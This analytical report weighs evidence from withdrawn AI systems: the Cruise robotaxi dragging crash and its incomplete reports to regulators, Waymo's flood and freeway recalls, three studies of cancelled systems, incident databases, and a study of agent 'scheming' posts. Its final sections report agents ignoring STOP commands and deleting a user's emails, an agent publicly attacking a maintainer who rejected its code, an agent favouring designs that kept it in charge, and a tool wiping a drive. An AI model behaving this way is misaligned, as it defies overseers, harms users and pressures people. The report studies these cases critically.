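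A company that finds a safety defect must also file a recall report, which describes the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Unlike a recall under the EU's AI Act, a US vehicle recall doesn't necessarily take anything out of service. Waymo owns its cars and can often carry out a recall by updating their software, so recall counts don't measure withdrawals.

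### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate its car's response. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car detected that collision and slowed slightly just before hitting the woman.

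She then fell out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Electrek (2024) reported that a camera still showed her legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. According to a passage of Exponent's report quoted by The Autopian, the software wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and so recorded a side impact. The car's left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped about 1.8 seconds after first touching her.

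The software was designed to pull over after a side impact rather than stay where it was, so the car moved off again and dragged the woman underneath it 20 feet. The software never recognised that she was there, and the car stopped only because her body caused technical faults.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit again. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 collisions that its software classifies as side impacts. If the cars stay put, other vehicles hit ten of them, mostly causing minor crashes. If they pull over, those ten crashes don't happen, but in one case the software has misjudged the collision, and the car terribly injures a person trapped underneath it. A developer who tested pulling over on 200 of these collisions would probably see only the benefits.

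The Cruise car misjudged the collision, but its specification was also at fault, because it let the car move without first confirming that nobody was underneath. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles, and the estimate implies a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such crash over that distance. A clean record up to October 2023 would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars were free of this danger.

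### What regulators were told

Cruise briefed regulators the day after the crash. Cruise says its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but Electrek reports that connection problems cut it short. Some employees already knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues giving the briefings, who learned of it while watching the video with officials (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). Fortune (2024) found that Cruise's early messages to some regulators said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

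Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA but included it in its 30-day report, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out. The California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises driverless passenger services, later ordered Cruise to explain why it had withheld information about the dragging and why, by the commission's account, it had provided no video (InsideEVs describes the order).

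California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. Its cars had kept running with the same pull-over rule for three weeks until then. Crash reports are meant to let regulators act sooner, but they have to include the details of the crash that regulators need to do so.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the briefings, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to government. Smith noted that GM was also a client of the firm, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete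 crash reports. In November it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Outsiders can still learn far more about this failure than about either of OpenAI's. Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the crash and its aftermath, draws on 109 pages from Quinn Emanuel and 86 redacted pages from Exponent. Cruise commissioned these documents after it had lost its permits and its regulators' trust, and the reporting order alone would not have produced them.

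### Why GM closed the business

Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%, according to Koopman. In 2024 it put cars back on the road in a few cities with people behind the wheel, but it never restored its driverless passenger service. That December GM announced it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

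GM's commercial reasons for closing Cruise are believable. But the crash and the way Cruise handled it had kept the company out of the market for more than a year while Waymo expanded, so the competition GM cited was partly a result of the failure. Someone who classified the closure by GM's announcement would record the cause as cost and miss the specific fault documented in the recall report, which Cruise had fixed a year before the business closed.

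### Waymo's cars on flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, as Waymo recounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Its software did not require it to stop, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank and did not explain why the car's designers had allowed it to drive in.

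Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to amend its recall report because the report did not describe a final remedy.

A month later, on 20 May, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo had not yet corrected how its cars responded to deep water. It had restricted where they could go, partly on the basis of official weather alerts, and the Atlanta road flooded before the National Weather Service issued any. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* presents this as the failure of a software patch, but the restriction depended on predicting floods rather than on cars stopping at them.

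Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since late April (TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Smith, the law professor, told the outlet that pausing was responsible in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather. By 25 May Waymo had also suspended service in a sixth city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

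Flooding disrupted Waymo's service again in November. On the 18th, the company paused rides in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell (2026), *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A car that blocks a street because it won't enter the water is much safer than one that drives in, so these events don't prove that the April fault remained. Five days later, Waymo paused Bay Area rides again, this time before the storms arrived (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). Seven months after the recall, it was still dealing with severe weather by keeping its cars off the road.

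### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction also began in April. In Phoenix, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones six times on two days. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. A passenger who wrote, "Genuinely thought we were about to die," described a car speeding past construction trucks with police in pursuit.

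Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating its software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July, the cars had either wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault is a specification failure much like Cruise's, because swerving away from a hazard is usually right, but not when it takes the car towards people working on the road. The second is unreliability. The update addressed both by improving recognition, changing the priorities and making cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

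Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One car also drove briefly onto the shoulder to try to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

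Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. By the end of the month, Waymo had kept its cars off freeways but had no final remedy. The second concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then crashed after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

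An earlier fix may also have failed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links this to features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, which are also useful in most situations. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software. A "remedied" entry in a recall database would therefore be unreliable evidence that the behaviour had stopped.

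According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall involved a collision or injury. The crash-reporting order does not cover near misses like these, although aviation has long collected reports of them. The public learned of the incidents from videos, the DMV and the recall filings. If Waymo had quietly stopped using freeways in September, the federal crash data might not have shown the fault at all.

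### Why the counts need miles

A crash count means little without the number of miles driven. Suppose one fleet reports 40 crashes over 2 million miles and another reports 120 over 30 million. The first fleet has 20 crashes per million miles and the second has 4, so the second fleet's crash rate is one-fifth of the first's even though it reported three times as many crashes.

How rare the 11 closed-lane incidents were depends on which trips are counted. They happened over 40 days. At 500,000 paid trips a week, the figure The Next Web gave in May, Waymo made about 2.9 million trips in that time, or one incident for every 260,000 trips. But most trips never use a freeway, and most freeway trips don't pass a closed lane. If, to use invented percentages, 5% of trips used a freeway and 1% of those met a closure, the cars had only about 1,430 chances to make this mistake and made it once in every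 130. The difference between the two rates illustrates why Waymo could regard the incidents as very rare while the DMV saw a car that could not be trusted near road workers.

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A fleet can achieve this average and still be worse than people in one situation, because

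overall crash rate = sum of (share of miles × crash rate) over all situations

The following invented rates, in injury crashes per million miles, give the same 82%:

| Situation | Share of miles | Robotaxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.9% | 0.7 | 4 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 0.1% | 20 | 5 |
| All driving | 100% | 0.72 | 4.0 |

In closed lanes, the robotaxi is four times as dangerous as a human driver, but these lanes barely affect its average. Waymo's real average is an especially poor measure of freeway safety, because the company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and drove most of its 270 million miles on ordinary streets.

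Whether a freeway ban makes people safer depends on how they travel instead. Over 100 million freeway miles, 1 million of them in closed lanes, robotaxis would have about 89 injury crashes at the rates in the table, and human drivers would have about 401. If passengers switch to human-driven cars, the ban causes more injury crashes than it prevents. If they take robotaxis on ordinary streets for the same distance, there would be about 70 injury crashes. Waymo kept its street service running, which makes the ban easier to defend.

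The ban also protects road workers, who get no benefit from a passenger's faster trip. They bear most of the risk in closed lanes, which an average over all miles hides. The DMV could not have known the true crash rate in those lanes because no crashes had happened there, and waiting for a reliable figure would have meant waiting for cars to hit people.

Waymo produced the 82% figure itself, but outsiders can check parts of it because NHTSA publishes the crash reports and Waymo releases data that researchers can match against them. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The study is a useful second measure because it relies on claims instead of crash reports, but Waymo took part in it and supplied the mileage.

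The human benchmark also involves judgement, because people don't report every injury crash to the police and Waymo adjusts the official figures upwards to compensate. A smaller adjustment would reduce Waymo's advantage, but it would take a very large error to remove an 82% gap altogether. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison. At the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, about three would be expected over Waymo's 270 million miles.

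The mileage is harder to check because the federal order does not require companies to report it. California publishes the distance driven under its testing permits, which was more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). This total excludes driving under the deployment permits that companies need for regular driverless service, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate for Waymo's passenger rides. If NHTSA collected mileage by road type along with the crash reports, researchers could calculate separate rates for freeways and ordinary streets without relying on the company's own analysis.

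## Three studies of cancelled AI systems

Nobody knows how many AI systems organisations use or how many they drop, so researchers cannot calculate a cancellation rate the way they can calculate Waymo's crashes per mile. Three research teams have instead collected the cancelled systems they could find and looked for common reasons for the cancellations. Two of these studies are several years old, and the third came out in 2026.

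### 61 cancelled government systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers automated decision systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. From February to September 2020, researchers at the Data Justice Lab asked experts for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They found 61 systems, including 32 in policing and law and 12 in welfare. They then examined 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

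Most cancellations had more than one cause, so these counts add up to more than 61:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
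| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

"Effectiveness" here means whether a system did what it was designed to do, which is close to reliability. Officials doubted the effectiveness of half of the systems, but this is weaker evidence that withdrawals reveal unreliable AI than it looks, because only 40 of the 61 cases involved a system that a government had piloted or used. Of the rest, 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, and three were systems that never got past development. The bans also inflate the count for legal action, since nine of the 19 cases were city council votes. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which succeeded.

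The list has no entry for cost, so it can't show how often money mattered. The researchers also relied largely on published material and acknowledge that they often could not tell whether press coverage had influenced a decision. Because they used press coverage to find cases, their sample probably contains too many systems that journalists had investigated.

### 40 campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied how campaigns against harmful algorithms succeed. They began with cases they knew from earlier research, went through every report posted before 2024 in three incident databases, consulted experts and ran extra searches for countries outside the West. From these they chose 40 campaigns that covered many fields and had enough public documentation for a timeline. In 24 of them, the owner or an authority abandoned the algorithm in at least one place. Because the researchers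 selected cases this way, that 60% share is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed.

They found that campaigns tend to go through six phases, though some skip or repeat a phase:

1. Discovery: outsiders learn that the algorithm exists or that it may do harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, for example by testing its outputs or requesting records.
3. Dissemination: they spread their concerns through protests, social media or the press.
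4. Dialogue: the owner responds, sometimes by denying the problem.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the algorithm.
6. "Death": the owner moves away from the algorithm, and people it harmed may seek redress.

The public learned of Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot in October 2018, when researchers published a paper about it. Students requested records and later started a petition. The city replied in June 2020 that the pilot had ended, and that September, nearly two years after the paper, the city council banned predictive policing. Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, went offline two days after a user posted screenshots of its harmful advice.

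The difference fits a pattern that Johnson and colleagues found across their cases. Owners dropped consumer products faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. Chatbots were also easier to remove than algorithms built into a bureaucracy. Court cases took longest. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to settle a case about cuts to home care. A fast withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that a system was especially bad, since it may only mean that the people affected could see the mistakes and post them online.

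Few owners explained their decisions publicly. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts influenced some of these decisions, but could not confirm this from public sources. The sample is also dated, with four chatbots and no agents among its 40 systems, so the study cannot show whether the same phases apply to failures like those of OpenAI's long-running model.

### Incident reports and a practitioner survey

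Chappidi and Singh looked for reasons for abandonment in two places. The first was the AIAAIC repository, a crowdsourced collection of AI incidents and controversies drawn from public reports, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched for 13 words, such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", in the field that records the owner's response, and found 143 entries. They then removed those that did not involve an AI system or an actual abandonment, leaving 91. Owners had stopped 85% of these systems after deployment, and 81 of the cases involved ethical concerns.

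Therefore, only about 4% of the entries were abandonments, but the true share may be higher because the search would miss any entry that nobody had updated after the shutdown. New York's business chatbot could not have counted either, because it was still online at the time.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems, recruiting them through professional networks. They kept 28 of 36 complete responses. The 28 practitioners described 12 abandoned systems, 5 that they thought their organisation should have abandoned, and 23 whose development they considered justified.

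The table shows how often each type of reason came up. Some of the repository counts in the paper's text differ from those in its summary table, so this table gives both. The survey column combines the 12 abandoned systems with the 5 that continued.

| Type of reason | Repository, text (of 91) | Repository, summary table (of 91) | Survey (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
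| Feedback from users, staff, experts or the public | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational factors | 3 | 10 | 9 |

The largest discrepancy is in organisational factors, which are given as either 3 or 10 cases. The table lists 23 cases for development problems, but the text gives that number for problems with a model's performance alone, so the table may have left out the other three. Neither difference affects the main result, which is that ethical concerns dominate the repository cases, while development problems, resources and organisational factors lead in the survey.

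### Why the two samples disagree

The simplest explanation is that the samples contain systems at different stages. Most of the repository cases had been in use, but only one of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey had reached deployment. A project can run out of data or money during development, when its model has had little opportunity to discriminate against anyone.

The people reporting the cases also had different information. Journalists and campaigners hear from people a system has harmed, but rarely see its budget. Practitioners know about the budget, the data and whether managers lost interest, but may not hear from the people affected. Some practitioners may be reluctant to describe harm caused by their own work, even anonymously.

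Finally, the repository collects harms and controversies, so it will mostly contain systems that caused them. Suppose organisations cancel 1,000 AI systems, 50 of them because of harm to the public. Reporters hear about 30 of those 50 but only 5 of the other 950. A repository based on their stories would contain 35 cases, 30 of which (86%) involve harm, although harm caused only 5% of the cancellations. If researchers instead surveyed the owners of 20 systems picked at random from the 1,000, they would have a 74% chance of finding at most one that was cancelled because of harm. The two samples could differ this much even if every case in them were described accurately.

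The repository figure of 81 out of 91 therefore can't support the claim that most withdrawals show misbehaviour. Ethical concerns are not necessarily about misbehaviour. In 41 cases they involved privacy or security, where people may object to a system's purpose rather than its behaviour. Problems with a model's performance came up in 23 cases, or about a quarter. Bias or discrimination came up in 41 cases, which may overlap with the others. It can come from a badly chosen goal, unreliable predictions or the system's purpose.

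The survey figures also don't show that misbehaviour is rare among abandoned deployments, because 11 of the 12 abandoned systems were never deployed. A fair estimate would need a sample of systems that organisations had used and then dropped, whether or not anyone complained, and none of the three studies has one. Their samples also overlap. Johnson and colleagues searched the same repository as Chappidi and Singh, and several well-known cases, such as a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, appear in both of the older studies. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if their samples were separate.

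### The objection from money and management

The survey seems to support the sceptic's objection that cancellations mostly reveal tight budgets and poor management, as does other research. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about failed AI projects, and that 84% of those from industry mainly blamed their leaders. The paper counts only one of RAND's five root causes, the use of AI on problems it cannot yet solve, as a genuinely technical limitation.

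Engineers have an obvious reason to blame their managers. Even if they are right, a management mistake can still produce a specification failure. This would have happened if a manager had chosen the goal from which the online shop's assistant learned to send customers away.

The development problems in the survey also seem to be more than ordinary project trouble. In 7 of the 12 abandoned projects, practitioners reported that they had no clear criteria for success or could not get reliable examples of correct answers. One team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations, apparently on fishing vessels, but could not measure this directly, so the practitioner suggested using a list of vessels involved in illegal fishing instead. A model trained on that list might have learned to find illegal fishing rather than labour abuse. The team gave up before building it, so the case shows how a specification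 failure can begin but provides no evidence of how a system behaves in use.

None of the 12 practitioners gave a lack of resources as the only reason for cancelling a system. But they could tick as many reasons as they liked, and the survey did not establish which one was decisive.

Deployed systems provide clearer examples. In December 2017 the Illinois child welfare department declined to renew its contract for Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that scored children named in abuse allegations from 1 to 100. The tool had given 369 children under nine a "100 percent chance of death or serious injury" within two years, but failed to predict two deaths that became public controversies. Redden and colleagues cite reports that the department's own records were full of errors and often did not link siblings' cases. The way the department had awarded the contract also caused a scandal. An entry reading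 "contract not renewed" or even "poor performance" would not show that the tool raised far too many alarms and still missed children in danger.

In England, Durham's police force used a model called HART to predict whether people in custody would reoffend. The force stopped using it in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refining the model and meet ethical and legal requirements, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Fair Trials, a group that campaigns for fairer criminal justice, says the force used it until 2021. When researchers had tested HART on custody records from 2013, it correctly identified about 53% of the people who turned out to be high-risk, down from an estimated 73% when they built it. A model that does worse on new cases needs more updating, which costs money, so the force's explanation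 may be true and still be a sign that HART was unreliable.

The evidence is more ambiguous in Los Angeles, where the police dropped PredPol in April 2020. The software used past crime data to predict where crimes would happen. BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief blamed the pandemic's financial effects and said activists' concerns were not the reason. He put the projected cost at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). But an earlier review had found that the department could not measure the software's effect on crime, partly because its data on how long officers spent in flagged areas were too vague (MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*). Proof that PredPol prevented crime would have given the chief a better reason to keep paying for it. But the review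 doesn't prove that the software failed, so cost may have been the real reason.

When the stated reason for cancelling a system is "cost", an investigator should ask whether the money would have gone on licences and servers or on staff to correct the system's mistakes.

### Systems that come back

Johnson and colleagues use the word "reincarnation" for an abandoned system that reappears elsewhere or under another name. PredPol did both. While some cities were ending their contracts, dozens of others still had contracts, many previously undisclosed. The company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired intellectual property from Geolitica. SoundThinking was still maintaining versions of the predictive policing algorithms when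 Johnson and colleagues wrote their paper.

Abandoned systems are harder to count when some stay in use elsewhere or return later. Johnson and colleagues class PredPol as abandoned, although other police departments kept using it. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that owners had only changed or had brought back, but they could not exclude those that will return later. Several practitioners in their study expected to revisit abandoned projects if they had more time or staff. Renaming a system can also hide its known faults. PredPol was renamed Geolitica, and a police department that looks up the new name may not find the criticism of PredPol.

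Even when a cancelled product isn't used again, its developers sometimes take the design to other projects. In 2015 New Zealand's social development minister stopped a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse, after critics had warned of false alarms and bias against poor families. Some of its developers later worked on similar tools elsewhere, including one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Oregon modelled a child maltreatment tool on Allegheny's and dropped it in 2022, after reports that such tools could worsen racial disparities. Comparing related systems could help to answer the sceptic, because a fault that appears under different managers and budgets is more likely to come from the design than from the management.

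Even a permanently cancelled system can affect later decisions. Frimpong warns that its scores and categories may remain in an organisation's records, where staff treat them as facts, though he has no direct evidence that this happened at Amazon. Most owners in the cases Johnson and colleagues studied did not reconsider decisions made with the abandoned algorithm, and as far as the researchers know, nobody screened the rejected résumés again. A new model trained on such records can learn the old one's mistakes.

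## Incident databases and catalogues of agent misbehaviour

Johnson and colleagues, like Chappidi and Singh, found cancelled systems by searching public databases of AI incidents. The editors of those databases set out to record harm rather than shutdowns, so their rules determine which failures researchers can find and whether an entry mentions that the owner shut the system down. Newer collections catalogue agent misbehaviour found in social media posts, companies' own publications and test records. They include misbehaviour that did not lead to a withdrawal, so they are a useful check on evidence from withdrawals.

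### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a published source, such as a news article or court filing, to the AI Incident Database. An editor then attaches it to an existing incident or writes up a new one. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether there was a specific event, whether it harmed or nearly harmed anyone, whether the source identifies an AI system, whether the harm would probably have happened much the same way without that system, and whether the evidence is adequate. Editors check what the sources establish but do not investigate the event themselves, which is why so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

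Suppose a newspaper reports that the online shop's assistant paid a £4,000 refund to a fraudster. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the date, the system, its developer, its deployer (the shop) and the harmed party. If the shop switches the assistant off a month later, an article about the shutdown becomes another source under the same entry. The editor may record the shutdown as a "response" or add an optional dated note, but no standard field shows whether the system is still in use or why its owner stopped using it.

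Some incident titles record that a deployment stopped. In the *AI Incident Roundup* list for May to July (Atherton, 2026), one title begins with the Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspending Hellobike's robotaxis after a car hit two pedestrians. The title for the Waymo car that floodwater swept into a creek in San Antonio does not mention that Waymo suspended its service there.

The database's rules leave out many of the failures that could end a pilot. Errors that occur only in testing don't normally count, and neither does a wrong answer that nobody relied on. New York's chatbot would therefore be an "issue", the database's category for hazards without a known harmful event, unless someone could show that a business owner had followed its advice. A near miss counts only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If staff review every recommendation in a pilot and catch a dangerous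 one, the review is arguably a safeguard working as designed, so the case would not qualify, and a well-supervised pilot may leave no entry. In a classification that the MIT AI Risk Repository publishes, only 2% of the database's incidents happened before deployment, though a language model did the classifying.

The AIAAIC repository is broader because it accepts controversies as well as incidents. According to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open collection. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 of its entries, included systems that had caused no confirmed harm but faced a government investigation or public criticism. The repository is the most useful of the three databases for studying withdrawals because it has a field for the owner's response, where Chappidi and Singh found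 their 91 abandonments.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of submissions. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

1. Software selects events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
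2. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which plausibly could, and discards any others.
3. The models also label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a summary and fill in fields such as country, industry, type of harm and severity.
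5. Software looks for similar entries, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The OECD does not verify the news reports in its monitor. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD expects that later ones will probably become a separate event. OpenAI began rolling back its flattering update four days after it began the release, so even that withdrawal would barely have fallen within the four days. New York closed its chatbot 22 months after the first exposé. A story that only announces a shutdown might also be left out, because it reports neither harm nor a risk of harm.

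| Database | Who finds the cases | Size | Where a withdrawal would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitters and editors | Incident numbers up to 1,618 in July 2026 | As a response or an optional note |
| AIAAIC repository | Contributors using public reports | 2,109 entries in October 2025 | In a field for the owner's response |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | About 18,712 entries in early November 2026 | Possibly as a separate event |

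These sizes are not comparable. Editors of the AI Incident Database sometimes merge duplicates, so it has slightly fewer incidents than incident numbers. They also combine related events. For example, a single entry covers at least seven Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes in Arizona and California on several days. The OECD's total includes hazards, and its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* labels Poland's purchase of military drones as one. The labels can also contradict each other. Two entries, both dated 30 October 2026, describe a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One states that AI tools helped the thieves find weaknesses and launder the money, while the other attributes the theft to human hackers and reports no AI involvement.

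### One deleted inbox in several collections

In February 2026, an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw ignored commands to stop from Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. The agent had access to her email. The event is number 1542 in the AI Incident Database, and according to its title there, the agent "tried to delete" her emails.

*Scheming in the wild*, a study of posts on X by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, appears to include the same event. It describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails despite several "STOP" commands and later acknowledged that it had violated its instructions. The study leaves out users' names, but the ID number of the post it cites encodes the date 23 February, the same date as in the database. The two summaries differ on how much damage the agent did, and neither shows whether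 Yue kept using it.

The OECD's monitor then recorded the study itself as an event. Its single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, is based on 15 articles about the study from 27 and 28 March. The software labelled 14 of them as an incident and one as a hazard, so nearly 700 cases became one "incident". Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a study like this would be an issue, and editors would look for separate events within it. Yue's inbox therefore counts once in the database, once among the study's cases, and as a small part of one entry in the monitor.

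### Searching X for scheming

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, wanted to find misbehaviour that never reaches the news. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being covert, or covert without being misaligned. They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four steps:

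| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or shock, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores each post from 0 to 9, and those with at least 5 stay | 895 posts |
| The researchers merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

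The cheap model was instructed to keep anything doubtful, and the stronger one to choose the lower score when in doubt. A post scores 4 if the behaviour is unusual but an ordinary explanation remains plausible. It scores 5 if scheming is the likelier explanation, even if the evidence is partial or the behaviour is minor. A score of 7 requires behaviour that would concern a sceptical expert.

The total depends heavily on the minimum score for inclusion. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum of 6 would have left 182 and a minimum of 7 only 30. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly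 call for such behaviour.

To check Claude's scoring, the researchers compared it with that of two human experts on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, and the experts scored 0.70 against each other. This suggests that Claude scores clear cases reliably, but it can't rule out rare errors that would matter in a sample of 183,420. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 500, it would add about 365 false cases, or 41% of the 895. A test on 52 irrelevant posts would have a 90% chance of containing no such errors.

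Some of the listed cases also rest partly on the agent's own confession. In one, a user accused an agent of recommending a design that kept it in charge, and the agent admitted to a "control bias". Chatbots often give in to users who insist, so an admission under pressure is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. Deleted files are better evidence, but they don't reveal a motive either. Google's coding tool Antigravity was supposed to clear a cache but erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstood instructions may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming. In the terms used for withdrawn systems, many of these agents may have been unreliable rather than misaligned.

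### What the fivefold rise means

Incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last month of the study. To find out whether people were simply talking more about AI, the researchers compared this with two broader counts:

| Count | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
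| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

If incidents had grown only as fast as the posts that passed the first screening, there would have been about 111 in the last month instead of 319, so more discussion can't explain the whole rise. But both comparisons measure how much people posted, whereas the risk per task depends on how much they used agents. OpenClaw and several models designed for long tasks came out during these months. If, for example, people had given agents 1 million tasks in the first month and 5 million in the last, the rate would have been 65 incidents per million tasks at the start and 64 at the end, and the agents would have behaved no worse.

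Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that wider use, more capable models and changes in what people report could also explain the rise in incidents, and they do not claim that models became more inclined to scheme. A fivefold rise would still matter to the people who lost files, even if the rate per task had not changed.

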